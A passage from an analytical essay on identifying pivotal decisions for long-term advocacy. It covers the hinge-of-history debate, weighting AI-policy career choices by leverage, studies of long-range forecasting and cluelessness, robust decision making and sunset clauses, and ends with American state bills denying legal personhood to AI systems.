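The other argument is that influence has been growing and will probably continue to grow. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and torture, and had never heard of most of the dangers that could end humanity. We would rather this person had left money to us than spent it on what seemed most important at the time. MacAskill thinks people today are better placed even than people in 1970, who didn't know about nuclear winter and could do little useful work on AI. Our successors will probably see us the same way.

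The gain from passing on resources can be large. Suppose a donor has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right use for her money, which would do 1 unit of good, and her successor will have an 80 percent chance. She should be willing to lose up to 0.2 units to let the successor choose.

MacAskill takes seriously some arguments that the present is special, and considers the speed of economic growth the strongest. Growth of even 2 percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years, because the economy would then have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present period is therefore unusual, and people are inventing new technologies, including dangerous ones, unusually fast. Civilisation is also still small and on one planet, so each person's resources are a relatively large share of the total. But he thinks these facts make the next few thousand years special,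 not the next few decades in particular.

#### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill discusses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that vast numbers of people will live after us, so if it were true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

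Dropping that assumption changes the odds. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is humanity's last, and a 90 percent chance that 10 million more will follow. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining, so the chance that it is the most influential is at least 10 percent. In Mogensen's notation, where *N* is the number of centuries that remain, the right starting point is the average of 1/*N*. Dividing 1 by the average of *N*, which is about 9 million, would wrongly give a chance of one in 9 million.

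Mogensen's own example counts people instead of centuries. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance that you are among the million most influential is at least one in 77,000. That is still low, but mainly because so many people are alive now, which doesn't affect whether you should act now or later. Counting centuries makes more sense for questions of timing, and it strengthens the objection considerably.

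In practice the two philosophers disagree less than this suggests, because MacAskill also treats possible extinction as a reason to spend sooner, although he counts it separately from influence.

Mogensen also finds the inductive argument weak. It mostly compares the present with the past, and offers little evidence on whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. It also covers only the good that direct spending can do, while a donor has to choose between spending and investing. If the value of investing has risen just as fast, the trend gives her no reason to prefer investing. The boundary between the two is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and much political campaigning does both.

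MacAskill has since become more open to the idea that the near future is special. He later put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. He expects several of the mechanisms that could make institutions permanent to follow in quick succession. His figure is a personal estimate, and a decade can be important without anyone knowing how to influence it for the better. Still, someone who accepts the figure should not expect important decisions to be spread evenly over the next thousand years.

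#### Why the search can do without an answer

A searcher needs to find some unusually influential decisions, and these can exist in an ordinary century. Li Si was surely wrong that Qin's chance to conquer its rivals came once in ten thousand ages, but Qin did conquer them by 221 BC, and emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years. The decision he advised on was pivotal whether or not he lived at the most influential time in history.

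MacAskill anticipates this kind of reply and rejects it. He argues that if a later time will be even more influential, altruists should save their resources for it, however good the present opportunities are. This is partly right about money, since a good opportunity now has to beat saving. But saving is less attractive than the 17,000-fold return suggests. A fund can fail because someone steals it, a government seizes it or its managers adopt other aims. If the chance of failure is 1 percent a year, the fund's expected share of the world economy after 200 years is about what it is today, and the sevenfold gain disappears.

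Diminishing returns also limit how much anyone should save. Each extra dollar spent on the best decisions of 2226 will do less good than the one before. The first thousand dollars spent on an excellent decision today may therefore do more good than the last thousand spent from a huge fund in 2226, even if that later time is more influential on average.

Some resources cannot be saved. A legislative aide who could have put an amendment into the telecommunications bill in 1995 could not have kept that opportunity for later. She could have spent the week recruiting a successor instead, but the successor would have been working on a different bill. For each candidate decision, then, the useful comparison is between what an effort would achieve now and what the same effort could realistically achieve later.

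### Weighting each period by leverage

Trevor Levin makes this comparison for AI policy in a 2026 post for the newsletter Multiplier. People who work on AI often plan around a single deadline, the date by which they expect some very powerful system to exist. Levin suggests asking instead when the most important decisions about AI will happen, and spreading the answer over several periods. Some of these decisions, such as how to use the technology once it is reasonably safe, may come well after it is developed.

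His example is someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective through 2036 and make no difference after that. If she expects the powerful system at the end of 2033 and treats that as a deadline, the two options come out equal, because she can work seven years without the degree or five years with it, and 5 × 1.4 is 7.

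For the importance of each period, Levin uses rough figures from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He then multiplies them by how much leverage he thinks a person will have in each period:

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Importance × leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
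| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The years before 2029 have the smallest share of the importance but the largest share of the total.

Levin gives the early years more leverage for two reasons. If the crucial decisions come soon, few people will have worked on them, whereas if they come later, world leaders and many others will have had time to get involved. It is also easier to aim at the near future, because we probably know which companies, countries and politicians will matter. He admits that his weights are "quite possibly" totally wrong. They come from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question.

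We can check how much this matters by trying other weights. The last two columns below show the value of the student's work up to 2036, in the same units as the products above:

| Leverage in the four periods | Share of the total in each period | Value of working now | Value of taking the degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15%, 25%, 20%, 40% | 60 | 63 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32%, 26%, 21%, 21% | 75 | 63 |
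| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44%, 24%, 19%, 13% | 90 | 63 |
| 1/2, 1, 1, 2 | 6%, 19%, 15%, 60% | 52.5 | 63 |

The distribution changes a great deal, but the student's choice is less sensitive. Working now is better whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it will be from 2029 to 2036. Levin's figure of 3 could therefore be more than double the correct value without changing his conclusion. His weight for the years after 2036 does not affect her choice, because the degree has no effect by then.

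If leverage rises over time, as in the last row, she should take the degree. MacAskill's inductive argument is a reason to expect this, since people in the 2040s will know far more about AI than anyone does now. Levin's reasons are about how crowded the field is and how predictable its main players are, while MacAskill's is about how much people know. Both could be right, so the weights depend on which considerations matter more for a particular decision. Knowledge probably matters more for choosing the terms of a permanent treaty, while an uncrowded field probably matters more for getting a routine reporting rule into a bill.

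The importance figures are also uncertain and come from one person. If the years before 2029 had only 5 percent of the importance and those from 2029 to 2036 still had 45 percent, working now would need more than 3.6 times the leverage to beat the degree, so Levin's weight of 3 would no longer be enough.

Levin does not rule out studying. He notes that a degree is a fairly flexible investment, because it is still useful if the decisions come later than expected. Research designed for a particular situation in the 2040s is riskier, since that situation may never arise.

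### Too late and too early in AI policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the group's findings, warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" and uses the internet as its main example of a missed window.

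The internet's first designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in the 1970s, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers treated the episode as an isolated incident and did not fix the underlying weaknesses. By the time businesses and the public had moved online, it was too late to redesign the internet's basic structure.

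The example shows that an early design can be hard to change, but it is less clear that a good policy was available. Stricter security in the 1970s might have made the network slower, more expensive and less open, and another network might have overtaken it. Early rules can also go too far, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes of some early efforts to regulate activity online. The indecency ban of 1996 is a likely example, and the United States was probably lucky that the courts struck it down so quickly.

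Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that new institutions are hard to change once they exist and that they limit what later governments can do, which is a further reason for care. Experts disagree about how AI will develop, so whoever designs an AI agency now has to guess what it will need to handle. A poorly designed agency may do damage for much longer than a poorly designed reporting form.

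Bommasani and colleagues recommend an option between strict rules now and doing nothing, which is for governments to adopt measures that produce evidence. These include requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, protecting employees who report dangers, and collecting reports of accidents. Governments then learn more while they wait. The measures also address the risk that companies will withhold evidence of harm, which delay alone does not. Tobacco companies told the public that the science was uncertain while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, so a government that relied on them for proof could have waited for decades. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

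The opposite mistake is to act early on a poor forecast. Leicht (2025), in *Powerless Predictions*, argues that the AI safety campaigns of 2023 did this. The campaigners were good at predicting the technology, he says, but designed their policies for the politics of the moment. He lists four developments they failed to anticipate:

- Businesses found more uses for AI, which gave governments an economic reason not to restrict it. Leicht blames this for the failure of the international safety summits, which he says came at the hands of France.
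- AI safety became a partisan issue after campaigners allied themselves closely with political parties. The next American administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI.
- The amount of computing power used to train a model became a less precise guide to how dangerous it was. Many proposed rules relied on this measure, and Leicht thinks its weakness contributed to the veto of SB 1047.
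- Companies had their own reasons to make their models reasonably resistant to misuse. Warnings of imminent harm then looked exaggerated, and the people who had made them lost credibility.

Leicht says campaigners could have foreseen all this, but he does not point to anyone who did in 2023, and Fischhoff's experiments show how easily people overestimate how predictable past events were. The repeal is his best example, because foreseeing it took no special insight. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order, and everyone knew there would be an election in 2024. It would have been much harder to guess how quickly engineers would get more out of the same computing power.

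He recommends better preparation and does not suggest that the campaigners should have waited. He thinks progress on AI policy happens mostly in short windows, for example after the first major case of misuse or the first obvious wave of job losses. A group with no allies or record on the subject will lose control of the debate to groups that have them, such as trade unions if the subject is jobs. He therefore wants each organisation to bet on one prediction and build its staff, alliances and proposals around it. Many will bet wrongly, but somebody should be ready for whatever happens.

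Specialists who each prepare for a different event can together have a better chance of success than the same number of generalists. Suppose one of five equally likely events will open the next policy window. A specialist has a 30 percent chance of getting its policy passed if its own event happens and no chance otherwise, while a generalist has a 5 percent chance whatever happens. A single specialist therefore has a 6 percent chance overall, barely higher than a generalist's. But with five specialists, one for each event, there is a 30 percent chance that one succeeds, compared with about 23 percent that at least one of five generalists acting independently does.

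This assumes the list of five events is complete. If something nobody listed opens the window, all the specialists fail, while the generalists still have their 23 percent. The specialists do better only if there is at least about a three-in-four chance that the event is on the list.

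## Whether pivotal decisions can be recognised in advance

Preparing for a decision is worthwhile only if somebody can tell beforehand that it will matter. Politicians and journalists seem confident that they can. Risi, Sharma and colleagues note in *Predicting history* (2019) that a web search for "historic moment" turns up more than 100 uses a month. They tested such judgements by checking how well the perceived importance of American diplomats' messages at the time matched historians' selections decades later.

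### The diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues studied 1,952,029 cables that the State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most covered routine matters, such as officials' travel plans. Government historians later selected 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

The diplomats never rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers estimated it from 22 labels. These showed, for example, whether a cable was secret or urgent, and whether the president or secretary of state needed to see it. Two historians who knew the period decided how much each label should count.

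The researchers also trained an algorithm on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978 and on the historians' choices for those years. They then tried both methods on about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| | Labels | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that historians also chose | 17 | 27 |
| Share of picks that were right | 2.2% | 13.5% |
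| Share of the 168 that the method found | 10% | 16% |

About 0.05 percent of cables picked at random would be historic, so the labels did roughly 40 times better than chance and the algorithm about 260 times better. But both missed most of the historic cables, and most of their picks were wrong.

The task is hard mainly because historic cables are so rare. On a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, the labels scored 0.86 when the researchers mixed the historic cables with an equal number of others, but only 0.05 on the full collection. Similarly, if one decision in a thousand is pivotal, someone who can classify any decision correctly nine times out of ten will flag more than 100 ordinary decisions for every pivotal one.

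The two methods shared only three correct picks. Together they found 41 of the 168 cables, about a quarter, so a searcher with two very different ways of making a shortlist should probably use both.

Of the algorithm's 173 wrong picks, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones. The historians may have printed only one of several cables on a subject. If we count these 83 picks as correct, 55 percent of the algorithm's picks were right.

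Its failures to identify important cables are harder to excuse. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about the department's policy of not hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration, but historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

The philosopher Arthur Danto had predicted this kind of failure. He argued that even a chronicler who knew everything that had happened so far could not tell which events were significant, because their significance depends on what happens next. Risi and colleagues conclude that he was largely right, though their results contradict the extreme view that significance cannot be predicted at all.

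However, the historians' choices are a poor measure of whether a decision was pivotal. A cable reporting a revolution belongs in the record even if nobody who read it could have changed anything, while a decision that quietly prevented a war may leave historians nothing to select. The study therefore doesn't measure contingency or long-run value.

The comparison may also be unfair to people at the time. The labels mostly recorded who needed to read a cable and how soon, and diplomats might have done better if asked directly what historians would care about. And the algorithm learned from six years of historians' choices, which nobody had in 1979.

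The results are more useful for making a shortlist than for making the final judgement. Risi and colleagues suggest that a version of the algorithm designed to miss as little as possible could find more than 80 percent of the chosen cables, but with many more false alarms. That might suit a searcher who still intends to score every candidate.

### Forecasts over decades

Historical significance depends on the interests of future historians as well as on events. Plain facts should be easier to predict, but surprisingly few old long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague and that most have no baseline for comparison. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. This was close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion, but anyone who had assumed that the population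 would keep growing at its 1975 rate of about 1.8 percent a year would have made almost the same forecast.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that are easier to judge. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how they turned out. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 people whether particular countries would declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also predicted which countries' borders would change. He chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

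The table shows their average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always predict the average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
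| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The average rate is a demanding baseline because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody knew at the time. People still beat it over 10 and 25 years on both subjects. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts made about half as much error as this baseline. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance of declaring weapons to the countries that did so in that period and 9 percent to those that didn't.

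Experts on borders did no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because political scientists know much less about what makes borders move than engineers know about what it takes to build a nuclear bomb. Most policy decisions are probably closer to border changes than to bomb-building in how well they are understood.

The study also suggests two ways to improve a forecast. One is to average several people's answers, which beat most individuals and helped most over 25 years. The other is to calculate long-term risks from short-term ones, because people tend to underestimate how fast a risk builds up. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *n* periods is:

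1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A law with a 10 percent chance of repeal in each five-year period has a 41 percent chance of repeal within 25 years, but someone estimating the 25-year figure directly might well guess 20 percent.

These results come from a small, hurried exercise in which only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear experts, people spent about a minute on each country, and just three countries changed their status. Tetlock's earlier, much larger project was less encouraging. Experts forecasting one to five years ahead had trouble beating simple extrapolation on leadership changes, economic indicators and, most relevant here, policy changes.

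A good forecasting record in quiet times may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. The experts scored better because no attack came, but they would have scored worse if one had. The outcome of a single decade is not enough to tell whose estimate was closer to the real risk.

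The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions for dates up to 2100. In 2025 it scored the first questions whose outcomes were known. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

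The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so we can't use the early scores to decide whom to believe about 2100. A commentary on the tournament, *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, argues that its long-range answers are closer to an opinion poll than to forecasts.

### Predicting what a decision will do

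The economist David Rhys Bernard, in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, distinguishes forecasting the state of the world from forecasting the impact of an action. Someone can correctly forecast that Pakistan will test a bomb without knowing whether a particular treaty would have prevented it. An advocate needs the second kind of forecast to know what difference a decision will make.

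In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard measured how quickly predictions of impact get worse over longer periods. He used eight randomised trials of programmes in poorer countries, such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, that followed people for 5 to 20 years. He used a statistical method to predict each programme's later effects from its early results. For example, the method might estimate the effect of deworming on income after ten years from only the first two years of data, and then again from the first six. Bernard compared these predictions with what the trials eventually found.

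The errors grew gradually, and in roughly a straight line, over the 20 years. He then worked out how much of a predicted effect a reasonable person should believe. Suppose that before seeing the prediction she would have guessed that the programme had no effect, give or take some amount. She should multiply the predicted effect by:

1 / (1 + *N*/*P*)

*N* is the variance of the prediction's error, and *P* is the variance of her original guess. If the two are equal, she should expect half the predicted effect. If the error variance is nine times as large, she should expect a tenth, and if it is 99 times as large, a hundredth. If the error variance grows in proportion to time, the share she should expect takes eleven times as long to fall to a hundredth as to a tenth.

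In Bernard's best-case estimate, the weight on a prediction falls to a tenth after 561 years according to his report's summary, but after 1,600 years according to its introduction. On these figures, a prediction for year 50 would keep between 55 and 78 percent of its weight, which would be good news for anyone planning over a few decades. But the data stop at year 20, and Bernard warns that the results can be wildly different if the errors grow along a curve instead of a straight line. Laws also have to survive elections and court cases, unlike trials of cash grants.

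*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, a related paper by Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Wang, covers nine trials. The statistical predictions were too low on average, so early results tended to understate the long-run effects. This is a reason not to assume that every effect will fade quickly.

People can also predict the results of trials. Bernard's proposal to pay superforecasters led to a study in which 511 people made 25,980 forecasts of the short-run and long-run effects of seven trials. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined forecasts for 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in a field did no better than other academics, and more confident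 people were less accurate. An advocate who wants to estimate a law's effect should therefore average several people's forecasts, without giving more weight to confident people, and reduce the result somewhat.

None of this extends to the time spans that interest longtermists, which Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they think incomplete data and nonlinear change make forecasts over many decades or centuries very difficult.

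### When nobody knows whether an effect is good

Forecasters may be wrong about how large an effect is, but some philosophers think we can't even tell whether most long-run effects are good or bad. G. E. Moore observed in 1903 that people can compare the effects of two actions only over a fairly short time. In 2000 James Lenman developed this into an objection to judging actions by their consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman's life, not knowing that Adolf Hitler will be one of her descendants.

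The argument has four steps:

1. Almost any action affects who meets whom and when, and therefore which people are born later.
2. Those people will do things whose total effect is far larger than the effect the original person intended.
3. Nobody can foresee what they will do.
4. So knowing an action's immediate effects tells us almost nothing about whether its total effects are good.

In 2016, Hilary Greaves partly answered the worry that we can't foresee the distant effects of our choices. A bandit deciding whether to spare a woman's life has no more reason to expect that her descendants will include a tyrant than that they will include someone who stops one. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so he can base his choice on the effect he can foresee, which is that she will live if he spares her.

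But Greaves thinks many real decisions raise a different problem, which she calls "complex cluelessness". Suppose a health programme saves children's lives and so changes how fast a population grows. A larger population might exhaust its farmland, or it might produce more inventors. There are specific reasons to expect either result, and they don't simply cancel out, but nobody knows how to weigh them.

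Suppose a law does 2 units of good now and will later do either 50 units of good or 50 units of harm. If both outcomes are equally likely, the law's expected value is 2 units. If the chance of the good outcome is known only to be between 45 and 60 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −3 to 12 units, so the law's immediate benefit no longer settles whether to support it.

We may not know whether even preventing human extinction would have good long-run effects. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that people who want to prevent extinction often assume the long-term future will be good on balance, when we may have little or no idea whether it will be.

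#### Possibilities nobody has listed

In essays published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worse than uncertainty about known possibilities, because many consequences have never occurred to us and we can describe others only in vague terms, such as "society becomes wiser". We can't give a precise probability to something we haven't thought of. We also can't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel, because we have no evidence that they do. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares equally about all consequences often has no basis for preferring one option to another.

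In 1996, supporters of Section 230 could foresee more online discussion and its critics could foresee more libel, but nobody could have seriously estimated its effects through social media companies that did not exist yet. Those effects may now be larger than the ones people discussed at the time.

An advocate can always make her best guess. In the example above, she might settle on 52.5 percent, which makes the law worth 4.5 units. But she has no good reason for choosing 52.5 percent rather than 47 percent, at which the law does more harm than good.

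Another reply, which philosophers call "bracketing", is to set aside any effects that nobody can assess and choose according to the rest. This would let the bandit spare the woman and a government run a health programme, but it would also remove much of the longtermist's reason to search for pivotal decisions, because distant effects are usually the first to be set aside.

It may be more promising to look for intermediate goals that would help in most futures, such as avoiding war or ensuring that governments can be removed from power. DiGiovanni could fairly reply that "most futures" includes only those somebody has imagined. Still, people have seen many wars and dictatorships, so we have much better evidence about those than about the effects of a particular family tree.

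The objection also weakens as the period gets shorter. A law's effects over 30 years are uncertain, but advocates can look at how similar laws turned out. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years can therefore accept much of what Lenman and DiGiovanni say about the distant future and still have reason to search for pivotal decisions. The objection doesn't justify doing nothing either, because the long-run effects of doing nothing are just as obscure.

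### How rare are such decisions?

The philosopher David Thorstad has a more moderate objection. He accepts that some actions have enormous foreseeable benefits in the long run, and gives the search for large asteroids that might hit the Earth as a likely example. But he thinks such actions are rare, for three reasons.

First, very large effects may be so improbable that they add little to an action's expected value. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10 chance of doing 10 units of good, a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 100, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing 1,000. These add 1, 0.1 and 0.01 units of expected value, so about 90% of the total comes from the smallest effect. If the chances were instead 1 in 10, 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, they would add 1, 2 and 5 units, and the largest effect would contribute the most. Thorstad thinks most decisions are like the first case.

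His second reason is that an action's unintended good and bad effects often cancel out. The third is that people can only choose options they have thought of. Even if an excellent way to improve the distant future exists, most decision-makers have never heard of it.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) finds that the answer depends partly on one's attitude to tiny probabilities. Under the model of fading effects described earlier, options aimed at the far future usually have the highest expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, this is only because they offer a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. A person who refuses to bet on such chances will agree with Thorstad more often. *When decay meets stakes*, a forum essay, argues that long-term priorities can still make sense if the stakes grow faster than our foresight declines. The arithmetic is correct, but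 Thorstad's first reason is that he doubts this happens often.

His third reason is the easiest to address, because horizon scans and the other methods of listing candidates are meant to bring neglected options to people's attention. Searching for pivotal decisions can also be worthwhile even if they are rare, as long as they matter enough. Suppose one decision on a shortlist of 20 matters 1,000 times as much as each of the others, but nobody can tell which one it is. Working on a decision picked at random from the list would still have about 50 times the expected impact of working on an ordinary one, given equal leverage.

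Thorstad also uses a stricter standard than a pivotal decision has to meet. He considers choices whose effects in the very distant future outweigh everything else. A law that shapes a country for a century can be well worth finding even if it makes no foreseeable difference in a thousand years.

### Choosing when forecasts fail

If nobody can predict which future will occur, it may be better to choose a policy that works tolerably in most of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out a way to do this in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The method, now called robust decision making, has these steps:

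1. List the possible policies and the main uncertainties, and build a computer model that links them to results.
2. Run every policy through a large number of simulated futures.
3. Identify the conditions in which the most promising policy does badly.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run the simulations again.
5. Repeat until further changes stop helping, then ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

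Probabilities come in only at the last step, so people who disagree about what will happen can work on the same analysis.

Lempert and his co-authors compare policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result in some future and the best result that any of the policies achieves in that future. Suppose governments are choosing between three policies for the central Arctic Ocean. The table shows made-up values, with regret in brackets.

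| | Few fish | Many fish, fleets obey limits | Many fish, fleets cheat | Fragile ecosystem | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on fishing | 40 (0) | 40 (60) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 60 |
| Fishing with annual limits | 35 (5) | 100 (0) | 20 (20) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Ban with a review every ten years | 38 (2) | 80 (20) | 30 (10) | 35 (5) | 20 |

The permanent ban is the best policy in three of the four futures, but in the fourth it gives up a valuable fishery for no benefit. The ban with reviews is not the best in any of them, but its largest regret is only 20.

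Next, the analyst looks for the weak point of the ban with reviews. It loses most when fish are plentiful and fleets are honest, because fishing starts years later than it could have. One remedy is to allow a small, closely supervised test fishery from the beginning. Suppose this changes the four values to 37, 88, 33 and 30. The largest regret falls from 20 to 12, but the policy does slightly worse if the ecosystem is fragile. Someone especially worried about that future might reject the change.

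For the last step, call the chance of plentiful fish and honest fleets *p*, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Among the original three policies, the ban with reviews has the highest expected value if *p* is between about 12 and 44 percent. Below that range the permanent ban is better, and above it annual limits are better. Governments may all agree that *p* is in the middle range even if they never agree on its exact value.

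In the book's example, about how quickly the world should reduce pollution as its economy grows, none of the fixed policies did well across all the futures. The most robust policy set a strict target but relaxed it if meeting the target became too expensive.

When options are compared by regret, adding one that nobody chooses can change which of the others looks best. Suppose someone proposes drilling for oil in the Arctic, which would be worth 100 in the future with few fish and 0 in the other three. The best result in the future with few fish is now 100, so the regrets there rise to 60 for the permanent ban, 65 for annual limits and 62 for the ban with reviews. The permanent ban now has the smallest maximum regret of the original three options, although none of their results has changed. A searcher should check whether her conclusion depends on an option or a future that she doesn't take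 seriously.

The method also does not solve DiGiovanni's problem. A computer can run a million combinations of fish stocks and fleet behaviour, but none will include a new disease unless someone thought to add it.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

Because a simulation can leave out something important, it helps if people can correct a policy later. Legislators have three common ways to provide for this:

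- A review clause requires someone to examine the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it.
- An expiry clause, also known as a sunset clause, ends the law on a certain date unless the legislature renews it.
- An adaptive plan states in advance which developments should lead to which changes. For example, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods tracks sea levels and brings forward or delays new defences according to how fast the water rises.

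A review clause does little to make a law less persistent, because the law stays in place if the government does nothing. The clause may also achieve little, since a government can ignore a critical review.

Expiry clauses can greatly shorten the life of a law. A law with a 2 percent chance of repeal each year lasts 50 years on average. If it also needs renewal every ten years and has a 70 percent chance of getting it each time, the average falls to about 21 years. An advocate who adds such a clause to a law she is sure about therefore cuts its expected life by more than half.

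The clause is worth more if she isn't sure the law is good. Suppose the law does either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm a year, and people find out which within ten years. With the clause, legislators then renew a good law 90 percent of the time and a harmful one 20 percent of the time. Without it, either kind of law has a 2 percent chance of repeal each year.

| | No expiry date | Renewal every ten years |
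|---|---|---|
| The law is certainly good | 50 | 35 |
| 60% chance that it is good, 40% that it is harmful | 10 | 16 |

With these numbers, the expiry clause is better if she is less than about 72 percent confident that the law is good. But this depends on legislators telling good laws from bad ones. If they renewed both kinds 70 percent of the time, the clause would cut the uncertain law's value from 10 units to about 4, because it would shorten the life of good and bad laws alike.

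Renewal often depends on who holds power and how much attention the subject gets. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the Patriot Act of 2001 had set to expire at the end of 2005. Either decision might have been right, but an expiry date alone does not ensure that anyone weighs the evidence.

Some laws do much of their good because people expect them to last. If a ban on Arctic fishing will probably end in ten years, a company may start designing ships to use when it does. Expiry dates are also dangerous where a short lapse in the law could do permanent damage, as with deep-seabed mining. In both cases a review clause is safer than an expiry date.

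An expiry clause sometimes wins the votes a law needs to pass. If it raises the chance of passage from 10 to 25 percent but cuts the law's average duration from 50 years to 21, the expected time in force rises slightly, from 5 years to about 5.3. The advocate should then check whether a milder clause would win the same votes.

After its first 16 years, the Arctic fishing agreement continues for five years at a time unless a member objects. Its supporters therefore do not need to win a new vote, but a single government can end it. The Antarctic mining ban is harder to undo because it cannot lapse through neglect, although later governments can correct a mistake through a review.

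## The method applied to current decisions

By December 2026, lawmakers and diplomats were working on several questions that might be called pivotal, and four of them make a reasonable test of the method. Whether an AI system can have legal rights and who may own resources in space get little attention, while a national AI law for the United States gets a great deal. The fourth, a pause on connecting data centres to the Texas power grid, is included as a contrast because it made headlines in August and had largely ended by late November.

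### Whether an AI system can be a legal person

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, sign contracts and sue. No American state treats an AI system as a legal person, and some have ruled it out in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also denies personhood to land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes a similar bill by Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard and lists Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the other states that have passed or considered one. Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also worried that a company might blame its software for a car crash and avoid paying.

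A bill in Ohio goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts, running companies or marrying, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wanted the legal status of AI to be clear "no matter how sophisticated" it was.

State legislatures and governors make these decisions. Most legislatures convene in January, so the next round of bills will probably come in the first half of 2027. A legislature can ban AI personhood permanently, ban it until a fixed date, pass a law only on liability, or do nothing. The sponsors' examples are mostly about liability, and a law could hold owners and developers liable for the harm their systems cause without settling whether an AI could ever have rights.

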